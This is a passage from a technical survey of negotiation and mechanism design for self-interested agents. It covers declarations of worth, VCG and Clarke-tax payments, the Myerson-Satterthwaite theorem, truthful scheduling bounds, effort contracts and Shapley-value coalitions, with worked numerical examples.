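Each agent offers to bear its stand-alone cost plus half of the extra work, as two tidy agents would. The agents can tell which strategy to use because the costs are public.

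The next table gives Zlotkin and Rosenschein's conclusions. "Efficient" means the recommended strategies waste nothing, and "stable" means neither agent gains by departing from them.

| Encounter | Strict: efficient | Strict: stable | Tolerant: efficient | Tolerant: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both agents welcome the other** | | | | |
| Both goals are worth achieving alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
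| Only one goal is worth achieving alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither goal is worth achieving alone | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Only one agent welcomes the other** | | | | |
| The other agent can afford the cheapest role | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The other agent cannot afford the cheapest role | no | yes | no | yes |
| The agent that welcomes the other could not afford to act alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
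| **Both agents would rather be alone** | | | | |
| Both can afford half of the extra work | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One cannot afford half, but the other could make up the difference | no | no | no | no |
| One could not afford to act alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### When a low declaration hands over the choice

In the three-slot example, each agent would have a cost of 8 alone, and the roles cost 2 and 6. Suppose the goals are worth 10 to agent 1 and 14 to agent 2. If both agents declared these worths, agent 1 would get the role that costs 2 and agent 2 the role that costs 6. Under the min-sufficient strategy, both declare 8, and each has an expected cost of 4.

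An agent that declares less than 8 lets the other agent decide. If agent 1 declares 7, agent 2 can demand that agent 1 take the role that costs 6. This threat is supposed to keep declarations from falling below the stand-alone cost.

But the threat is weak if agent 2 believes what it hears. Suppose agent 1 declares only 2 and agent 2 believes it. The best offer agent 2 can then make is to take the role that costs 6 and leave agent 1 the role that costs 2. Agent 2 prefers this to acting alone at a cost of 8, and agent 1 has reduced its cost from 4 to 2. To deter the lie, agent 2 would have to refuse to make such generous offers.

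Refusing a deal to an agent that declares a low worth is wasteful when the declaration is true. If agent 1's goal is worth only 3 to it, an efficient deal has to leave it with an expected cost of no more than 3. But if agent 2 offers that deal to every agent that declares 3, an agent whose goal is worth 10 will declare 3 too. The verdicts in the first two rows of the table can both hold only if agent 2 can tell the two situations apart, which it can't do if worths are private.

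### When neither agent could afford to act alone

Strict and tolerant mechanisms give different results only when both agents declare less than their stand-alone costs. If the costs stay the same but each goal is worth 6, neither agent would pursue its goal alone at a cost of 8. Together they can achieve both goals for 8, which leaves a surplus of 12 − 8 = 4.

Under the min-sufficient strategy, both declare 6. The strict mechanism then stops the negotiation, and the agents lose the whole surplus. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, the outcome is still stable, because a lower declaration would not lead to a deal either.

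This verdict assumes that a rational agent never declares more than its true worth, but here overstating can benefit an agent. If agent 1 declares 8, it alone appears able to act without help, so it gets to make the offer. It can propose a lottery that gives it an expected cost of 3 and agent 2 an expected cost of 5. Agent 2 gains 1 by accepting and would probably get nothing by refusing, while agent 1 gains 3. But if agent 2 refuses and the mechanism holds agent 1 to its declaration, agent 1 has to carry out its goal alone at a loss of 2.

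The tolerant mechanism lets the agents bargain after both declare 6. They split the surplus, so each has an expected cost of 4 and a utility of 2. This is efficient, but agent 1 can do better by declaring *T* − *w*₂ = 2. The declared worths then add up to exactly 8, and the only acceptable deal gives agent 1 the role that costs 2. If both agents try this, their declarations add up to only 4 and there is no deal. The true utilities are:

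| | Agent 2 declares 6 | Agent 2 declares 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 declares 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 declares 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

Declaring 2 is never worse than declaring 6 in this table, and it is better if the other agent declares 6. Agents have a reason to make low declarations when a mechanism gives them a second chance afterward.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein reply that an agent may be unlikely to depart from the strategy, since it would need to know the other's worth to be sure of gaining. That defence is weak, because a moderate understatement can raise an agent's expected utility even without that knowledge. Suppose agent 1 thinks agent 2's worth is equally likely to be 5 or 7, and expects agent 2 to declare it truthfully. If agent 1 declares 6, its expected utility is 2. If it declares 3, the agents reach a deal in both cases, and its expected utility is 3.5.

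The recommended strategy is partly at fault. If both agents declared 4, each would still have an expected cost of 4. An agent that declared less would lose the deal, and one that declared more would do more of the work, so these declarations are a Nash equilibrium. But an agent with a worth of 3 cannot safely declare 4. If it met an agent with a worth of 6 that declared only 4, they would fail to agree even though their true worths add up to 9. Because worths are private, the agents cannot adjust their declarations to avoid this.

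### When an agent has to compromise

In the mixed encounter from the earlier table, agent 1's cost of acting alone is 10 and agent 2's is 2, while the roles in the joint plan cost 8 and 4. No deal works unless agent 2 accepts a cost of at least 4. If its goal is worth 6, it declares 4 and agent 1 declares 10. Agent 2 then gets the role that costs 4, as it would if both agents declared honestly.

If agent 2's goal is worth only 3, it declares 3, and every role looks too expensive. Both agents have declared at least their stand-alone costs, so both mechanisms send them into a negotiation that must fail. Neither agent acts, although agent 2 could have achieved its goal alone at a cost of 2.

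If agent 1's goal is instead worth only 9, agent 1 declares less than its stand-alone cost of 10, and agent 2 gets to choose. Agent 2 then achieves its own goal alone at a cost of 2 rather than take on a cost of 4 in a joint plan. Agent 1 gets nothing, but the outcome wastes no utility, because any deal that helped agent 1 would make agent 2 worse off.

The example with the grey blocks, where both agents would rather be alone, shows how the min-concession strategy can fail. Each agent would have a cost of 2 alone, and the joint plan costs 8, so under the strategy each agent declares 4 if its goal is worth at least that much. If both do, the declarations add up to exactly 8 and each agent has an expected cost of 4. Neither gains by changing its declaration.

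With the earlier worths of 3 and 6, agent 1 declares 3 and agent 2 declares 4. The total is one short, so the agents get nothing, although honest declarations would have given each a utility of ½. Agent 2 could have secured the deal and a utility of 1 by declaring 5. The result is therefore neither efficient nor stable under either mechanism.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993), in *Negotiation with incomplete information about worth*, had already identified two situations in which both mechanisms end in conflict, and conjectured that adding ways to resolve conflicts would make the outcomes efficient and stable. In the grey blocks example, the conjecture holds if the agents can immediately toss a coin to decide which goal to achieve. When they declare 3 and 4, a fair toss gives them true utilities of ½ and 2. Neither can do better by changing its declaration, and no other deal would help one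 without hurting the other. This example does not prove the conjecture, which the 1996 paper leaves open.

### Is the mechanism for private worths incentive compatible?

The 1996 paper contradicts itself about incentive compatibility. It announces an incentive-compatible mechanism for unknown worths when it introduces private information. But after analysing the strict and tolerant mechanisms, it says that the mechanism is not incentive compatible, because agents do best by following the min-sufficient strategy instead of declaring their true worths.

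The later statement is correct. Agents with worths of 10 and 14 both declare 8 under the recommended strategy. If agent 2 declared its true worth of 14 while agent 1 declared 8, its expected cost would rise from 4 to 6.

Following the revelation principle, a mechanism could ask agents for their true worths and play the recommended strategies for them. Honesty would then be an equilibrium only if those strategies were already an equilibrium. The agents do not know which row of the table applies, so the strategies would have to be stable on average across all the rows that might apply. Zlotkin and Rosenschein check each row separately and do not show that the strategies are stable on average.

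## What can payments achieve when costs are private?

Every mechanism so far was designed for agents that can perform the same operations at the same cost and cannot pay each other. Neither condition holds for companies that buy services from each other. One courier may have cheaper vans than its rival, and only that courier knows how much cheaper. Agents without money could trade favours, but Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, points out that barter is inefficient because an agent that could help another may not need help in return. Money solves this problem, and the right payments can also give agents a reason to report their private costs honestly.

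### Paying the second-lowest price

Suppose a telephone asks three carriers' computers to bid for each long-distance call. The lowest prices the carriers would accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute, and each carrier knows only its own. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the first carrier has a reason to bid more than 18. If it guesses that the next bid will be 22, it might bid 21 and lose the call to the carrier whose minimum is 20. All three carriers also have a reason to spend money on predicting each other's bids.

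William Vickrey proposed a different rule in 1961. The lowest bidder still wins, but it receives the second-lowest bid, which is 20 cents here. A carrier's bid now affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. If the first carrier bids above its cost of 18 cents, it may lose a call that would have paid more than 18, and if it bids below 18, it may win a call that pays less than that. Neither can increase its profit, so bidding its true cost is a dominant strategy. The customer pays 2 cents a minute more than the winner would have accepted.

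### Charging agents for their effect on others

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea in the early 1970s to decisions that affect several agents at once. In the resulting Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it. When agents are planning together, an outcome is a complete joint plan with its roles, and agent *i*'s value *v*ᵢ(*x*) for plan *x* is the worth of the final state minus the cost of its role. The mechanism then chooses the plan *x*\* with the highest total reported value and pays agent *i*

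*p*ᵢ = (the others' total value under *x*\*) − (the highest total value the others could get if *i* were absent)

A negative payment is a charge. In the telephone example, the other carriers would have carried the call at a cost of 20 if the first carrier had been absent. They now have no cost, so the first carrier receives 20.

The couple who share a car show what happens when one agent's action harms another. Suppose getting to work is worth $10 to the wife and $7 to the husband. Driving herself costs her $2, driving straight to his own office costs him $1, and taking her first costs him $5. Their values for the three plans are:

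| Plan | Wife | Husband | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the car | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| He takes the car | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| He drives her, then himself | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The mechanism chooses the shared trip. The husband would get 6 if his wife were absent but gets only 2 from the shared trip, so she pays 4. She would get 8 if he were absent but gets 10 from the shared trip, so he receives 2. After the payments, she has 6 and he has 4.

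Neither can gain by lying. If he exaggerates the cost of the detour a little, the plan and his payment stay the same. If he exaggerates it by more than 4, the mechanism gives her the car and he gets nothing.

The general argument is short. If we add agent *i*'s own value to its payment, its utility is

(the total value of *x*\* to everyone) − (the highest total value the others could get if *i* were absent)

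Agent *i*'s report does not affect the second term. The first term is largest when the mechanism chooses the plan with the highest total value, and an honest report leads it to choose that plan whatever the other agents report.

This argument still holds when actions have side effects, because each agent reports a value for the whole outcome, including how the other agents' actions affect it. In the example with three slots, an agent gained by declaring a looser goal because this made it appear unwilling to take the harder role. Each goal was worth 8, acting alone cost 8, and the joint plan for both goals cost 8 in total. Under VCG, an honest agent 1 gets a utility of 8 in either role, because the payment makes up for the difference in cost. If it declares the looser goal, it gets at most 8, and the mechanism may choose a plan that leaves its real goal unsatisfied.

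### Who covers the difference?

In that example agent 2 also gets 8, so the agents' utilities add up to 16. The plan creates a total value of only 8, and someone outside has to supply the other 8. The couple's payments instead leave a surplus of $2, because she pays $4 and he receives $2. Letting either of them keep that surplus would give them a reason to lie. VCG thus produces honest reports and the best plan, but its payments need not add up to zero.

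The simplest example of the deficit is a sale between two agents. Suppose a buyer values an object at $10 and the seller values it at $6. Neither agent can gain without the other. Under VCG, the buyer therefore pays $6 and the seller receives $10, so an outsider has to contribute $4, which is the whole gain from the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other payments can solve this problem. Their theorem covers one seller with a single object and one buyer. The two valuations are independent random variables, each spread over an interval, and each party knows only its own. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile. Both parties value money in proportion to its amount. Under these conditions, no mechanism has all four of the following properties:

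- Honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
- Each party, knowing its own valuation, expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and not when the seller values it more.
- Nobody outside subsidises the trade.

Hurwicz's earlier impossibility result covered mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy. This theorem shows that the impossibility remains in this setting even when honesty only has to be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

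A mechanism has to reward agents for revealing valuations that favour trade. A seller who values the object at $3 could claim $4, so to keep this seller honest, the mechanism must leave them better off than a seller whose valuation really is $4. The rule for when to trade determines the average size of this difference. Any efficient mechanism that keeps agents honest therefore gives each party the same expected gain as VCG, apart from a fixed fee. But a fee would drive away the parties with the least to gain, such as a buyer who values the object at almost nothing.

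If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, the average gain from efficient trade is about $1.67, and the necessary subsidy is the same amount. The parties could avoid the subsidy by fixing the price at $5 in advance and trading only if both agree. Honesty would then be a dominant strategy, but they would miss some worthwhile trades, such as when the seller values the item at $6 and the buyer values it at $9. The average gain would fall to $1.25, three quarters of the gain from efficient trade.

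The theorem depends on how the parties value money. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can be possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This exception does not apply to the agents in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, who care only about expected utility.

### Why task sharing escapes the theorem

As we saw, when every task has a fixed cost, assigning the tasks that both agents declare by coin toss makes honesty a dominant strategy. It also wastes nothing, needs no subsidy and leaves neither agent worse off than it would be alone. The theorem rules out this combination of properties for a buyer and a seller.

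Task sharing avoids the problem because both agents know the cost function, so a postman cannot lie about how much walking he saves when another agent delivers his letter. If he hides the letter, he has to deliver it himself, whereas a buyer who understates a valuation takes on no extra work.

The problem returns if costs are private. Suppose each postman knows only his own cost per kilometre, and one offers to pay the other to take a letter. He is then buying a delivery from the other. If the ranges of their possible costs overlap, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies.

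### When staying out is not safe

An agent decides whether to take part in a mechanism by comparing it with staying out. In task sharing, an agent that stays out can always do its own tasks at its stand-alone cost, but when there are side effects, it may have no such safe alternative.

The wife in the car example has a utility of $6 after paying her charge. If she could refuse to take part and still take the car first, she would get $8, so she would stay out. But if her husband would take the car first, staying out would give her nothing, so she would rather take part and pay. Whether she takes part therefore depends on what he would do if she refused.

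*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a sale in which a buyer who does not get the object suffers a loss that depends on who does. The seller can exploit this. Suppose two countries each value a weapon at $1 billion, and each would lose $5 billion if the other had it. The seller can threaten to give the weapon to one country if the other refuses to take part. Each country would then pay up to $5 billion for a guarantee that nobody gets it, so the seller can collect $10 billion and keep the weapon. If the seller sold it instead, the winner would pay at most $6 billion, made up of $1 billion for the weapon and $5 billion to avoid the harm. The other country would pay nothing, since it would suffer the same harm whether or not it took part.

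Jehiel and colleagues find that a seller can in general collect money from agents who do not get the object. They also find that the seller does best not to sell if the harm is large compared with the buyers' profits. The example also depends on the seller being able to commit to carrying out its threat, much as earlier mechanisms depended on agents keeping their agreements.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, nevertheless find cases where an agent's best strategy is to stay out of the market, even though this does not protect it from the harm. The rules for what happens without an agreement therefore matter as much to designers of software agents as the payments do. Agents have a reason to stay away if the protocol lets an absent agent act first, but an absent agent can be forced to pay if the protocol lets the others act against it.

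### Voting on what to do next

Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed using Clarke's version of these payments to replace negotiation with a vote. Each agent assigns a positive or negative number to every candidate state of the world, and the state with the highest total wins. An agent pays a tax only if its vote changed the result. In one of their examples, five agents choose among three states, and the totals are −19, −10 and 29. Without the second agent's vote, the totals would have been 17, −22 and 5, so the first state would have beaten the third by 12. The second agent therefore pays 12, the total value the other agents lose by getting the third state instead of the first.

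To vote in a blocks world, an agent first has to decide how much each state is worth to it. Ephrati and Rosenschein consider three ways to do this:

- Give a state the full value of the goal if it satisfies the whole goal, and zero otherwise.
- Give credit for each part of the goal that the state satisfies.
- Subtract the cost of getting from that state to the full goal from the value of the goal.

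The second method can mislead an agent, because the agent may have to undo one part of its goal to achieve the rest. The third method accounts for this and can produce negative values. In an example with three agents whose goals conflict, the third method leads them to a state one move away from each agent's goal, and nobody pays a tax.

The agents cannot share the tax among themselves, because an agent could then gain by voting dishonestly. In the same example, the first agent values the winning state at 1. If it votes dishonestly, it can make a state win that it values at 0, while the other two agents pay 2 each. An equal share of the 4 units of tax would give it 1⅓, which is more than the 1 it lost. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore divide the population into separate voting groups and have each group's taxpayers pay agents outside it. They expect the tax to shrink as groups grow, since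 a single vote is then less likely to change the result.

The agents also have to fix each one's share of the work before they vote. If an agent that wants a state more has to do more of the work, it has a reason to understate how much it wants that state. Private worths caused the same problem without money. Dividing the work equally avoids this problem, but may require an agent to work for a state it dislikes.

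Coalitions are another weakness. If two agents both exaggerate their votes for the same state, it may win by so much that neither vote alone changes the result, so neither agent pays. Later work addressed other drawbacks, including the lack of privacy and the need for a central vote counter, which *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* set out to remove. *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) presents three meeting-scheduling methods that users of a closed system cannot manipulate. The more complex methods give users more privacy.

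### Honest planning with private costs

A customer who needs several companies for one job can use VCG to find the cheapest plan. *Cost-Optimal Planning by Self-Interested Agents* (Nissim and Brafman, 2013) develops this method for agents with different abilities, such as the trades needed to build a house. Each agent reports its private actions and their costs. A trusted centre computes the cheapest plan, then recomputes it with each agent left out in turn. Each agent is paid the amount by which the other agents' costs would rise without it.

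In their example, three vehicles can move two packages from A to B. The first vehicle can carry the first package cheaply, the second can carry the second cheaply, and the third is expensive for both. In the best plan, the first two vehicles carry one package each, at a cost of 3 each. Without the first vehicle, the total cost would rise from 6 to 8. Its payment is therefore 8 − 3 = 5, which leaves a profit of 2. The second vehicle gets the same, and the third gets nothing. These figures assume that a vehicle can carry only one package. If the second vehicle could carry both, the job would cost 7 without the first vehicle, and the first vehicle's payment would be 4.

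The customer thus pays 10 for work that costs 6. Nissim and Brafman recommend the mechanism mainly for markets where many agents have similar abilities and costs, since the premium is then small, or for customers who value the best plan at far more than the payments. They also assume that no agent is essential, because the formula gives an infinite payment to any agent without which no plan exists.

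They also describe a version in which no centre learns everyone's private information. Each agent searches for plans using its own actions and sends the states it reaches to the others. It can encrypt the private parts of a state, because the other agents only copy them. A trusted bank makes the payments. The design is safe because no agent takes part in calculating what would happen in its absence, a principle from Parkes and Shneidman's *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*. The guarantee is weaker than in the central version. Following the protocol is an agent's best choice if the others follow it too, whatever their costs, but it is no longer a dominant strategy.

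Nissim and Brafman measured how much computing time these guarantees add on standard planning problems. In one transport problem, an ordinary planner took 40 seconds, the central mechanism took 52, and the version that protects privacy took 712, even after they combined its separate searches. In a problem with four rovers, the times were 1, 17 and 67 seconds. The private version failed to solve one of the 13 problems within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Once the planner had found the best plan, computing the payments often took little extra time. Protecting privacy took much more, mainly because agents that hide information from each other have poorer estimates to guide the search.

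*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) uses the same approach for agents that communicate only with their neighbours in a network. The agents run one optimisation for the whole group and, for each agent, another that leaves that agent out.

### Why an early finish is harder than low cost

VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total value, but a designer may have a different goal. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied such a case in 1999, in which tasks are divided among *n* machines, each with a different owner. Each owner privately knows how long each task would take on their machine, and their cost is the total time the machine spends working. The designer wants to minimise the makespan, the time when the last machine finishes.

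Minimising the total work is easy. The designer gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it and pays that machine the second-shortest reported time. This is a separate second-price auction for each task, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But the last task can finish much later than necessary. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example, applied here to ten machines and ten tasks. Each task takes an hour on the first machine and slightly longer on any other. The auctions give all ten tasks to the first machine, which needs ten hours. With one task on each machine, all ten would finish in little more than an hour.

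Spreading out tasks to finish them sooner conflicts with honest reporting. Suppose two machines have four tasks that take an hour each on either machine, and a mechanism gives tasks *a* and *b* to machine 1 and *c* and *d* to machine 2. As long as machine 2's report stays the same, a truthful mechanism in effect offers machine 1 a fixed price for each set of tasks and gives it the most profitable set. Now suppose machine 1 becomes almost instantaneous at *a* and *b*, and slightly slower at *c* and *d*. Its profit from {*a*, *b*} rises by more than its profit from any other set, so it must still get exactly those two tasks. Machine 2 therefore still works for two hours, although moving one of its tasks to machine 1 would finish everything in little more than one hour. A mechanism that always moved the task would give machine 1 a reason to lie.

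Nisan and Ronen proved that, in the worst case, a deterministic truthful mechanism must take at least twice the shortest possible time. They also showed that the separate auctions never take more than *n* times the shortest time. The auctions minimize the total work, and the last machine cannot finish later than that total. The fastest schedule's total work is at most *n* times its finishing time, so the auctions' total cannot exceed that either. They conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could have a better guarantee than *n*.

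For two decades, researchers could raise the lower bound only from 2 to 3. The breakthrough, according to Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, was a bound of 1 + √(*n* − 1), the first to grow with the number of machines. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, who found that bound, then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). Their proof holds even with unlimited computing time, so the loss comes entirely from the need for honesty.

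Their proof constructs a bad case for any truthful mechanism with a finite guarantee. They consider tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. Given enough of these tasks, they find a central machine that shares one task with each of the other *n* − 1 machines, where the mechanism gives all the shared tasks to the central machine. It needs about *n* − 1 hours for them, although each of the other machines could do its shared task in an hour. One more task that only the central machine can do brings its total to about *n* hours, while the best schedule takes about one hour.

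Randomising the mechanism roughly halves the loss. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, designed a randomised mechanism whose expected finishing time is at most about *n*/2 times the optimum when *n* is large. Later that year, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, proved that no randomised mechanism can guarantee better than (*n* + 1)/2, even if honesty only has to maximise an agent's expected utility. Wang and colleagues proved the same bound separately, as did Li, who also found a mechanism that reaches it exactly for seven or more machines.

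The bound comes from a similar arrangement. A central machine has one task of its own and could share one task with each of the other *n* − 1 machines. Every task takes an hour on any machine that can do it, so the best schedule takes one hour. If a shared task were the only task, a mechanism that treats machines alike would give it to either machine with probability ½. Li shows that truthfulness, in a suitable limiting sense, prevents the mechanism from changing these probabilities when it considers the other tasks. The central machine therefore expects to work for

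1 + (*n* − 1)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 hours

These are worst-case results, so the loss may be much smaller for a typical set of tasks. For example, Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou showed that if the machines' times follow certain symmetric probability distributions, the loss under VCG grows much more slowly than *n*.

### Paying for effort nobody can see

The payments described so far give agents a reason to report their costs honestly, but they assume that an agent then does the work properly. In *Agents Contracting Tasks in Non-Collaborative Environments*, Kraus considers a manager agent that pays a contractor to do a task but cannot watch it work. The contractor chooses how much effort to put in, and its costs rise with its effort.

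If the result reveals the effort, the manager can use a forcing contract, which pays a set wage for the required result and nothing otherwise. In Kraus's example, an American robot on Mars pays a German robot to dig for minerals, which the German robot can do with low, medium or high effort. The American robot compares the value of each result with the wage it would have to pay, and finds that medium effort is best. It sets the wage just high enough that the German robot prefers the contract to its own maintenance work.

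Luck makes the problem harder because the result doesn't reliably show how hard the contractor worked. If neither agent minds risk, the usual solution is for the manager to keep a fixed amount and give the contractor the rest. Suppose a job yields either 20 or 10. High effort costs the contractor 3 and gives an 80% chance of the better result, while low effort costs 1 and gives a 40% chance. The contractor could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. If the manager keeps 14 whatever happens, the contractor expects 18 − 14 − 3 = 1 from high effort and 14 − 14 − 1 = −1 from low effort, so it accepts the contract and works hard without supervision.

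This contract puts all the risk on the contractor, which receives 6 after a good result and owes 4 after a bad one. A contractor that dislikes risk would demand a higher average payment. For this case, Kraus uses a procedure from economics. The manager finds the cheapest set of wages that would induce each level of effort, then chooses the level that gives it the highest profit.

Repeated work makes it easier to distinguish bad luck from low effort. The manager can add up the results over many jobs and impose a large penalty if the total falls too far below what the agreed effort should produce. With a well-chosen threshold, a contractor that makes the agreed effort rarely incurs the penalty, while one that persistently makes less effort eventually does. This scheme requires the agents to remember past encounters, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein's assumptions rule out.

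## What happens with more than two agents, and how much computation does it take?

Two agents either reach an agreement or they don't. With three, two can make a deal without the third, so an agreement for the whole group has to be good enough to keep every subgroup from leaving.

That is not always possible. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (1994), give an example with three postmen. Each would walk 4 km to deliver his letters alone. One postman could deliver the letters of any two in 5 km, or of all three in 8 km. A pair therefore saves 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 km, and the full group saves 12 − 8 = 4 km.

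The full group saves the most, but no division of the 4 km is stable. A pair will stay only if its two members' shares add up to at least 3 km. Adding the shares of all three pairs counts each agent twice, so twice the total saving would have to be at least 9 km, which means the group would need to save at least 4.5 km instead of 4.

Suppose the agents start with savings of 1, 1 and 2. Agents 1 and 2 can leave and save 1½ each as a pair. Agent 3, which now has nothing, can offer agent 2 a saving of 2 and keep 1. Agent 1 can then propose that all three work together again, with savings of ⅓, 2⅓ and 1⅓. But agents 1 and 3 could do better as a pair, so the process can continue forever.

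Game theorists call the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on the core. In this example, the core is empty.

### Dividing the saving by contribution

Zlotkin and Rosenschein divide the saving using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The agents join the group one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for what it adds to the total saving when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In task sharing, this means charging each agent the average cost of adding its tasks to those of the agents before it.

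Suppose a third parent, Cara, joins the carpool. She has children at schools Y and Z, so she would drive 6 km alone. Ana has children at X and Y, and Ben has children at X and Z. The round trips to X, Y and Z are still 6, 2 and 4 km. The costs that the parents add in each order are:

| Order | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Ana, Cara, Ben | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben, Ana, Cara | 2 | 10 | 0 |
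| Ben, Cara, Ana | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cara, Ana, Ben | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **3** |

The three averages add up to 12 km, the length of the combined job. An all-or-nothing lottery produces them exactly if Ana does all the driving with probability 4/12, Ben with probability 5/12 and Cara with probability 3/12. They save 4, 5 and 3 km on average. Since every school has its own road, splitting the distance of each trip equally among the parents who need it gives the same figures.

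For two agents, the Shapley value gives the same equal split as a product-maximising mechanism, but for three the results can differ. Suppose Cara's only child went to a fourth school, on a road that nobody else used. She would add nothing to the savings, and Ana and Ben would still save 6 km together. Maximising the product of utilities would give each parent 2 km, so Ana and Ben would leave and save 3 km each. The Shapley value would give them 3 km each from the start and Cara nothing.

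When costs are concave, no subgroup can gain by leaving a group that uses the Shapley value. With such costs, an agent's contribution to the saving never shrinks as the group grows. In any order of joining, each member of a subgroup joins after the subgroup's earlier members and possibly after other agents too, so its credit is at least what it would have been with those earlier members alone. The subgroup's credits therefore add up to at least what it could save by itself. Since this holds for every order, it also holds for the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

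The three postmen's costs are not concave, because one agent's letters add 1 km to another agent's round but 3 km to a round that already covers two agents' letters. The Shapley value gives each postman a saving of 1⅓ km. Any two of them therefore save 2⅔ km in total, but they could save 3 km by leaving the third and working as a pair.

Lotteries matter here because they let the agents divide the saving in any proportion. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a Tileworld encounter in which each of three agents needs seven steps to fill its own hole. In the best plan for all three, the agents save 17 steps in total, but agent 1 fills the other two agents' holes and saves only 4. It would rather work with just one of them and save 6. If the agents could divide the 17 steps freely, savings of 7, 5 and 5 would satisfy every subgroup.

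The theory also assumes that a subgroup's saving doesn't depend on what everyone else does. This is always true in task sharing, but it can fail when actions have side effects, because outsiders may help or hinder the subgroup.

### Choosing the order with cryptography

Calculating the Shapley value from its definition requires the cost for every subgroup, and *n* agents have 2ⁿ of these. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this by drawing a single random order of the agents. Each agent does the whole job with a probability equal to the cost it adds in that order, divided by the total cost. The agents need to calculate only *n* costs, and before the draw, each agent's expected saving is its Shapley value.

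For example, in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, Ana does everything with probability 8/12, Ben with probability 4/12 and Cara never. The first agent to join never saves anything on average. With concave costs, every agent wants to join as late as possible, so the agents need a way to draw the order that nobody can rig.

Each agent privately picks a random order, encrypts it and sends it to the others. Once an agent has received all the encrypted orders, it reveals its key. The agents then decrypt the orders and combine them by applying them one after another as shuffles. The result is random if even one agent picked its order at random, so an agent can protect itself even when all the others work together against it.

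Zlotkin and Rosenschein do not discuss an agent that refuses to reveal its key. The last agent to reveal can see the final order before anyone else, and could block the draw by withholding its key if it dislikes the result. One remedy is to put any agent that withholds its key first in the order, where it saves nothing.

### Lies in larger groups

The 1994 mechanism assumes that the agents know each other's tasks. Yagodnick and Rosenschein examined what happens when they have to declare them. They considered hidden, phantom and decoy tasks in groups of any size with subadditive costs, using the Shapley value and all-or-nothing deals. They report that:

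- hiding tasks never pays;
- an agent that declares phantom tasks always risks discovery, so a large enough penalty deters it;
- decoys can pay when costs are only subadditive, but not when they are concave.

The result for decoys follows from the same argument as with two agents. If decoys add *k* to the cost of the combined job, concavity means they add at least *k* to the liar's charge in every order, so the liar's probability of doing the whole job cannot fall.

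The result for hidden tasks is wrong for three agents, as it was for two. The earlier star with four 1 km roads gives a counterexample when a third agent is added. Agent 1 has letters for all four addresses, agent 2 has letters for addresses 1 and 2, and agent 3 has a letter for address 2. If agent 1 is honest, it expects to walk 5⅔ km. If it hides its letter for address 1, it does the whole job with probability 7/12 and otherwise makes a separate 2 km trip to deliver that letter, so it expects to walk only 5½ km.

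It is harder to benefit from hiding a letter when more agents have one for the same address. On a star graph, if *m* agents including the liar have a letter for that address, the liar benefits from hiding its own only if its probability of doing the whole job is still above 1 − 1/*m* after the lie. This threshold is ½ for two agents and ⅔ for three.

Decoys are also less reliable with more than two agents. Yagodnick and Rosenschein found no simple equivalent of the default decoy, which never hurts the liar when there are only two agents.

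The ring with the inner address *h* shows why. A decoy for *h* saved agent 1 about 0.22 km when agent 2 was its only opponent. If a third agent has a real letter for *h*, the combined job takes 9 km with or without the decoy, so agent 1 can't make it look longer. But the decoy increases the distance that agent 1 appears to add when it joins agent 2, which raises agent 1's expected walk from 4.5 to 4.83 km.

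### What counts as a concession to several agents?

In the monotonic concession protocol for two agents, a concession is a new offer that the other agent prefers. With several opponents, an offer that pleases one may displease another. Endriss compares seven definitions of a concession. They are equivalent when there are two agents and neither makes an offer that is worse for both.

He tests whether the negotiation always ends and whether it can deadlock, with the agents not yet agreed but none of them able to make a concession. He also asks whether the other agents can check that a concession is genuine when each knows only its own utilities.

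| Concession | The new offer must | Always ends | Avoids deadlock | Others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other agent | yes | no | yes |
| Weak | be better for at least one other agent | no | yes | if they communicate |
| Pareto | be better for at least one other agent and worse for none | yes | no | if they communicate |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | yes | yes | no |
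| Egalitarian | raise the lowest of the others' utilities | yes | no | no |
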